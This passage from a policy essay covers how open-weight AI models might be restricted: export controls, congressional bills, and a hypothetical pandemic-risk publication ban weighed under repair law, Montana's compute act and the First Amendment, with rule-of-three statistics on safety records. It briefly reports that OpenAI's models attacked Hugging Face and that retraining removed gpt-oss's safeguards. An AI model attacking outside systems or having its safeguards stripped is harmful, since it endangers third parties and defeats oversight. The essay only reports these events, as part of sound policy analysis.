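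Anthropic also had commercial reasons for its position. It sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, rules against distillation protect its product, and a large company can afford safety tests more easily than a small one. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said that was never his goal. His opposition to a ban supports that claim, because a ban would probably have helped Anthropic more than any of his three measures. The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pressed the government to restrict Chinese rivals on security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The report may refer to the measures Amodei openly supports.

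Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a position between the two camps that does not depend on anyone's motives. It calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that this does not exempt open models from a duty to reduce foreseeable risks.

### Why published weights escape export controls

According to The Decoder's summary of the Times report, senior administration officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with makers of Chinese open models. After the outcry in Silicon Valley, they turned instead to making American models more competitive. In early August the White House completed a framework under which companies would show the government their most advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, under its text, the framework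 cannot be read as restricting open models after their release. Officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately.

The law gave them few good options anyway. The controls on Fable 5 worked immediately because one company ran the model and could refuse to serve people. But Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), so anyone who had downloaded them could pass them on. American export controls also govern what leaves the country, and Kimi K3 was coming in.

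The essay *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not cover published weights. The United States could control exports of American open models, but developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy. Just Security argues that this would destroy open access and do little about misuse within the United States.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights would make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true for individuals but less so for businesses. Kimi K3 needs about a dozen expensive chips, so most American companies would use it through a cloud provider, which a government can inspect. A ban would therefore work best against companies that try to follow the law. A criminal could rent the same chips abroad for about $24 an hour, assuming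 the earlier price of $2 per chip per hour.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right points, most obviously chips. Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had trained its models on advanced Nvidia servers, some possibly in Thailand, one of the five extra countries covered by the Commerce Department's November chip rule.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed three different responses. The first was a House bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. A shutdown order would work on a model that runs on its maker's servers, but for published weights it would raise the same objection as the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047. As of early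 December, there was no sign that the bill had become law.

Senate negotiators have discussed a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes Reuters' September reporting on it. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge these decisions in federal court. The bill would also preempt state AI laws. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and there was no sign of an enacted law by December.

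The draft would create the legal process that Anthropic complained was missing in June. The power to block would matter for open models only before release, and only if their developers were within reach of American law. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to qualify. Open models were some months behind, so a fixed capability standard would cover them fairly soon, but a standard that rose with the best models might never cover them.

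The House has also considered the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote the use of American open models and publicize the risks of models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributes the bill to anxiety about China and reports that Congress "advanced" it on September 1. There was no sign that it had become law by December. Like the notices that Connecticut requires from unauthorized repair shops, the bill's warnings about foreign models would help customers but not third parties.

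On November 20 the two House committees published the results of an investigation they began in April. They compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, despite a 2012 warning from the House intelligence committee. Removing it later cost billions of dollars. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees discussed Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

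The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can usually replace a downloaded model much more cheaply than a carrier can replace its antennas, and the model can run without a connection to its maker. But a model, like a router, could have hidden faults, and the committees found that much of the models' use is hard to track. Their first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out where Chinese models are running. Both would be useful even if the danger proved smaller than the committees fear.

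On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs and other benefits across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Like the companies that signed the July letter, the group based its case on benefits, which leaves Congress free to decide that some danger outweighs them.

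## One restriction on model weights under repair, speech and compute rules

Suppose a state bans anyone from publishing a model's weights if testing shows that the model materially helps novices make a virus or other microbe that could cause a pandemic. A developer could still train the model, study it and sell access to it through its own servers. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have had a similar effect on some models, and so might the release tests that Dario Amodei proposed.

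Researchers would test the model by removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and giving it to people with no training in biology. A control group would have only the internet and older public models. Both groups would attempt harmless stand-ins for the steps in making a dangerous virus, and the researchers would compare their success rates.

### As an exception in a repair law

If legislators wrote this rule the way they write repair laws, access would be the norm and dangerous models would be an exception. The usual exemption for medical devices would be a bad template because it excludes a whole category without requiring evidence. A similar exemption for AI might cover every large model, including those that contain no information about viruses. Kansas's injury exception is a better template, since a manufacturer that withholds a part must produce physical evidence of the threat.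 But nobody should make a pandemic virus to prove that a model helps people do it, so a court would have to accept test results from safer substitutes.

Legislators would also have to define "materially". Defense Distributed complained that New Jersey's law on gun files was too vague, but the Third Circuit disagreed. Whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact, though sometimes a hard one. The judges contrasted this with laws the Supreme Court has struck down for making guilt depend on wholly subjective judgments. "Materially helps" might be such a judgment unless the law set a numerical threshold, such as requiring that novices with the model succeed at least twice as often as the control group.

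Legislators would then have to decide what the control group may use. Suppose 2 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone. A foreign company publishes a model that raises this to 10 percent, and an American company wants to publish one that raises it to 12. If the control group can use the foreign model, the American model raises the success rate by only a fifth and is legal. If it can't, the American model makes success six times as likely and is illegal, though banning it would protect few people while the foreign model is available. But measuring marginal risk against models already published would raise the baseline with each dangerous release, so the next one could be legal too.

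An exception would also be too weak, because it only frees a company from a duty to supply something. Kansas lets a phone maker withhold a dangerous part but doesn't stop it from selling the part. The pandemic law would stop a company from publishing weights even if it wanted to. It is more like the ban on supplying tools that break copyright locks, or Colorado's rule that farmers may not use repair tools to evade emissions limits.

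### Under Montana's right to compute

Montana's act binds only state and local government, not Congress, and the state's own legislature could probably override it with a later statute. The act would therefore matter most if a state agency, such as the health department, issued the ban as a regulation.

The department might first argue that the act doesn't cover publication. The Montana Legislature defined government actions as those that restrict the "common or intended use" of computational resources by their owner or the owner's "invitees", a property-law term for people the owner invites in. Strangers who download a model to their own machines are not obviously invitees. The developer probably has the better argument, which is that posting files online is one of the most common uses of a computer and that the act's definition of computational resources includes tools for disseminating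 information.

The department might also argue that publishing dangerous weights is not a "lawful purpose" because its own regulation forbids it. If that argument worked, every restriction would be exempt from the act. A judge would more likely ask whether the purpose was lawful before the regulation took effect.

The department would then have to show that the ban was "demonstrably necessary" to serve a compelling interest. Preventing a pandemic is surely compelling. The developer would propose milder measures, such as making companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, giving vetted researchers access to the model, or filtering its training data. The department could answer that the ban already allows the last two, because the developer could still give researchers access through its servers, and the ban would not cover a model that no longer helps novices after filtering. Checking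 DNA orders would help, but only if every supplier did it.

The ban might well survive if the test results were strong. It has a better chance than a rule requiring safety tests for every very large model, because it restricts only models that have failed. But the act also counts a government-imposed test as a restriction, so the department would have to justify making developers test their models before it knew which ones were dangerous. Without compulsory testing, a developer could avoid the ban by not testing its models.

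### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment is the most important obstacle to the pandemic law because it binds every level of government. Advocates of open models have often assumed that it protects them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, for example, describes long-standing protections for code as "genuine constitutional barriers" to restrictions. In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a digital rights group, told the Commerce Department that the department might have to tailor its policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

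Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, replied the next month in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argued that source code and weights serve different purposes. Programmers write source code partly for one another, which is why the Ninth Circuit protected Bernstein's code. Weights are billions of numbers that make a computer do something. Rozenshtein put the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the numbers.

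Researchers can learn about a model by running it or analyzing its weights, but Rozenshtein thought this was not enough to make weights speech, because people can learn about anything by examining it. He quoted Orin Kerr's example of a new kind of padlock: the best way to explain how it works may be to let someone take it apart, but that doesn't make selling padlocks speech. He also considered whether weights are scientific data, like readings from a seismograph, and answered that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world.

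He allowed two exceptions. If a ban stopped people from using AI models, it might violate the users' rights, much as a ban on selling a video game would. If somebody published weights as a protest against regulation, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny.

Rozenshtein wrote that courts have avoided treating the transmission of object code as protected expression, but the DVD ruling against Eric Corley treated even object code as speech when programmers share it with one another. This weakens the argument, because AI researchers exchange weights to study them, and a developer could say that at least this kind of sharing is speech.

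#### The case for protection

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, made the best case for the other side in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separated a model's weights from the algorithms that use them. Algorithms are instructions, which government may regulate fairly freely. Weights are data, and those of a language model represent a huge body of human writing that its makers chose and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis saw no reason why curation should lose its protection when the result is a language model.

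He also denied that speech has to be readable, pointing out that nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's, so its weights reflect a point of view. Chinese officials check models' training data and answers for forbidden ideas, which would be pointless if models could not express any.

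Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, also cited the public's right to receive ideas whatever their source. On this argument, readers have a right to see an answer even if no human wrote it. The Abundance Institute, in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), likewise told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment limits the department's power over the publication and use of open models.

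The CD comparison is imperfect because a CD player plays back a recorded song, while a model generates new sentences. Paradis acknowledged that models transform their material far more than a recording does, but thought this made no difference under existing law. His argument is strongest against a law that restricts models because of the opinions in their output, which the pandemic law does not do. For example, a state that banned models trained on criticism of the governor should lose in court.

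#### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Judges have so far avoided the broad question. In May 2025 a federal court in Orlando considered a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The defendant, Character Technologies, argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but declined at that stage to decide whether the chatbot's output was speech.

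Free speech groups objected. FIRE argued that the court had broken with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. EFF said that a chatbot's answers are often human expression because they reflect the user's instructions, but accepted that government can regulate chatbots with rules tailored to the harm. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

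The Third Circuit's decision on gun files the next month is more useful, although it does not concern AI. Defense Distributed argued that its files were speech because they contained information. The judges replied that information is not always speech and cited cases about aeronautical charts. Charts contain information, but pilots rely on them like a compass, so the First Amendment does not cover them. The court that compared charts to compasses treated a book about mushrooms as pure expression. A language model is hard to classify because people can use it to explore ideas about mushrooms or to get directions to follow.

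A developer who challenged the pandemic law in the Third Circuit would first have to show that people use the weights to communicate ideas. Most people who download weights run them, which favors the state. The developer would have a much stronger case by naming researchers who study the weights and describing what they learn than by merely asserting that weights are information. The court also remarked that laws against distributing computer viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

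Supporters of open AI have noticed that "code is speech" is a weak slogan. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Dean Ball as saying they must move beyond this "copium" and look for cases that show how creating and using AI is expression.

### Which test the ban would face

If a court held that publishing weights was not speech, it would apply rational-basis review, and the ban would easily survive. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argued that SB 1047 would survive even if some First Amendment protection applied. They said the bill restricted weights because of what the weights do, so the right test was intermediate scrutiny. They compared it to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. Salib argued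 separately, in a law review article, that AI outputs deserve the weaker protection that courts give to tools such as loudspeakers.

The three authors said SB 1047 would fail if the state rejected every developer's safety certificate unread or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. The pandemic law would have the same problem if the state's testers failed every capable model regardless of the results.

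But the argument about function fits the pandemic law less well than it fits a ban on DVD-unlocking software. That software works whether or not anybody understands it. A model helps a novice make a virus by explaining steps that the novice reads and follows, so the harm depends on what the words mean. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its meaning.

The state has two good replies. First, courts already give governments more room to punish people who distribute instructions for making illegal drugs or committing murder for hire. Paradis accepts that a law against AI systems generating such instructions would have legal support, but he objects to regulating the model instead of its output. Second, published weights run on private machines, so the state cannot step in when a model generates the instructions and must act before publication to prevent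 the harm.

Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to meet much the same standard as in Montana. Paradis notes that governments have sometimes passed that test in national security cases. But under strict or intermediate scrutiny, a state would struggle to show that its ban worked. According to the Third Circuit, Defense Distributed put its gun files back online in 2020 but screens out people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license. An AI developer could also screen out one state's residents, but anyone elsewhere could download the weights and post them again. A pandemic that began elsewhere would also spread into the state. A federal ban would be easier to defend, but it would not stop foreign developers.

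### Whether the ban is a prior restraint

Whether the law is a prior restraint depends on how the state enforces it. If developers run the tests themselves and the state prosecutes those who publish a model that failed, the law punishes publication afterward. If every developer needs the state's approval before publishing, the law is a licensing system, which is the classic prior restraint when applied to speech. The Third Circuit did not reach this question about gun files because it upheld the trial judge's dismissal of the case for lack of detail.

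American law normally prefers punishing unlawful speech afterward to requiring approval beforehand. But a conviction for releasing model weights would not retrieve the copies. A state that wanted to require approval in advance could still avoid the faults that defeated the export rules in Bernstein's case. It could publish a fixed test, give officials 30 days to apply it, and require them to prove their case in court before they could stop a release. It should exempt research papers and source code, since even Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment protects them.

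A failed test would also give the state evidence of a grave danger, which the government never offered against Bernstein. A judge might still doubt that the danger was *immediate*, since a novice with good instructions would need months of laboratory work.

The Supreme Court might clarify this if it takes Defense Distributed's case. Its request for a response from New Jersey is only a weak sign of interest, because a single justice can make such a request (Edwards 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). Even a ruling that all communicative code is speech might still leave lower courts to decide whether model weights are communicative.

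### How far the repair analogy goes

#### Who is harmed

A bad battery or brake repair endangers the owner and a few people nearby, but nearly all the victims of a pandemic that a model helped cause would have had nothing to do with the model. The closest cases in the repair debate are the Massachusetts dispute over remote access to cars and Cisco's argument about network equipment, since in both an owner's choice might put thousands of strangers at risk. Manufacturers' arguments were also strongest in those cases.

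#### Whether anyone can withdraw access

Legislators can try out a repair law and correct it later. The Librarian of Congress can let a repair exemption lapse after three years if it causes problems, and an independent body could revoke a mechanic's digital credentials. A leaked repair manual is as hard to recall as a set of weights, but the manufacturer can often change a password or update the software the manual describes. Nobody can update a downloaded model without its user's cooperation, so the trial has to come before publication, for instance by first letting people use the model through the company's servers.

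#### Who holds the evidence

In the repair disputes, the manufacturers who wanted the restriction also had the best access to the data, so their failure to produce much of it counted against them. Before a model's release, the developer who wants to publish has the weights and can test them. After release, nobody sees most of what people do with the model. The principle that whoever has the evidence should produce it favored repairers, but here it favors making the developer test first. Government testers can check the results if the developer gives them the model. They may have to keep some details secret, because a full account of how the model helped would help an attacker.

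#### Who owes the duty

Deere has a duty to the farmers who bought its tractors, but a developer has no duty to give strangers its weights. The pandemic law would take away the developer's freedom to publish its weights and other people's chance to benefit from them. Anyone who already had a lawful copy would keep it. The ban would therefore resemble a rule about selling dangerous goods more than a limit on repair.

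#### Who profits from restriction

A manufacturer that blocks independent repair often sells the repair itself, so regulators have good reason to be suspicious when it cites safety. With open weights, the companies that gain most from a restriction are usually competitors that sell access to closed models. The pandemic law would help them by blocking some of the strongest open models. But the developer of a blocked model could also sell access to it, and might earn more than it would have by giving the weights away. These financial interests are a reason to keep both developers and their rivals from running the tests that decide whether a model is blocked, but they aren't evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

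### What a clean record can prove

Supporters of open weights often point out that dozens of models are already public and no catastrophe has followed. Repair campaigners make a similar argument about the repairs that independent shops do every day. The arguments have the same form but differ greatly in strength, as some invented numbers illustrate.

If each repair independently has the same probability *p* of causing a serious accident, the chance that *n* repairs all go safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no accidents in *n* repairs, we can be 95 percent confident that the accident rate is below about 3/*n*.

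Ten million repairs without a serious accident therefore put the accident rate below about 3 in 10 million, but thirty model releases without a catastrophe put the catastrophe rate only below about 10 percent per release. If the true rate were 10 percent, thirty releases would still all be harmless about 4 percent of the time. We would need 30,000 harmless releases to lower the upper limit on the catastrophe rate to one in 10,000.

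These limits are upper bounds, so the true chance that a release leads to a catastrophe may be far below 10 percent. The calculation does not show that open models are dangerous, only that thirty releases are too few to rule out a risk most people would find unacceptable. The size of the harm matters too. Even at an accident rate of 3 in 10 million, the next ten million repairs would cause about three accidents, whereas a single catastrophic release could kill millions of people.

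The rule of three also depends on assumptions that often fail:

- Every trial has the same risk. A phone repair this year is much like one last year, but a new model may be able to do things that none of the previous thirty could.
- The trials are independent. Many released models are modified versions of one another, so thirty releases may amount to far fewer separate trials.
- Somebody notices every accident and connects it to its cause. The FDA found that people often fail to do this for medical repairs, and published models are harder to monitor.
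- Enough time has passed for the harm to appear. A faulty battery may burn within months, but an attacker might need years to use what a model taught them.

If people traced only one in ten repair-caused accidents back to the repair, the upper limit on the accident rate after ten million apparently safe repairs would rise to about 3 in a million, which is still reassuring. With the same poor detection, we would learn almost nothing from thirty apparently harmless releases, because the upper limit on the rate of harm would be about 95 percent.

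Testing can provide better evidence than waiting for a disaster. Suppose 20 of 100 novices with a model complete the stand-in tasks, compared with 5 of 100 in the control group. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the model almost certainly helps. Researchers could learn this in months, but they would still not know how many people would want to use the model to kill.

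The rule of three also applies to a model that passes. If none of 100 novices succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. If a thousand people tried to make a virus with the model, as many as 30 might succeed. A state that wanted more confidence would need a larger trial or easier tasks on which failure was more informative, and either change might delay harmless models.

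### A right to repair AI

Some people want to extend the right to repair to AI itself. In a talk that TEDxTallinn summarizes, Rumman Chowdhury, who cofounded the AI testing organization Humane Intelligence, described farmers fighting to fix their own AI-powered tractors. Chowdhury proposed that everyone should be able to report problems with AI systems, patch them or even retrain them for their own uses. In the panel announcement *The Symbiotic Right to Repair an Algorithm*, Schlosser, Raskin and colleagues ask what it would mean to repair people's trust in algorithms and give them a say in how the algorithms work.

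The repair argument has a clear basis in products that people own. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the spread of software had given companies new ways to limit repair (Khan (2023), in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*). A farmer whose tractor has an AI system that keeps mistaking a crop for a weed has much the same claim to correct the system as to replace a sensor. EFF asks whether a product is really yours if you cannot get what you need to fix it. But that argument doesn't cover chatbot subscribers, who have bought access to a service and not the model behind it.

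Chowdhury's proposals also require different amounts of access. Reporting a problem requires only somewhere to send the report and a company with a duty to answer it. Almost no safety argument applies to reporting, and it would help people who could never retrain a model. Patching might mean correcting a tractor's list of weeds, which does not require the full weights either.

Retraining is riskier, because it is also how OpenAI's researchers removed gpt-oss's safeguards. A company could let customers retrain a model on its servers, and could test the retrained model before they use it. Customers would then have less freedom than with a downloaded copy, and the company could still withdraw the model. There is little reason to accept those limits for a system that recognizes weeds. The pandemic law would still let the farmer download and retrain that system, because making it better at recognizing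 thistles does not help anyone make a virus.
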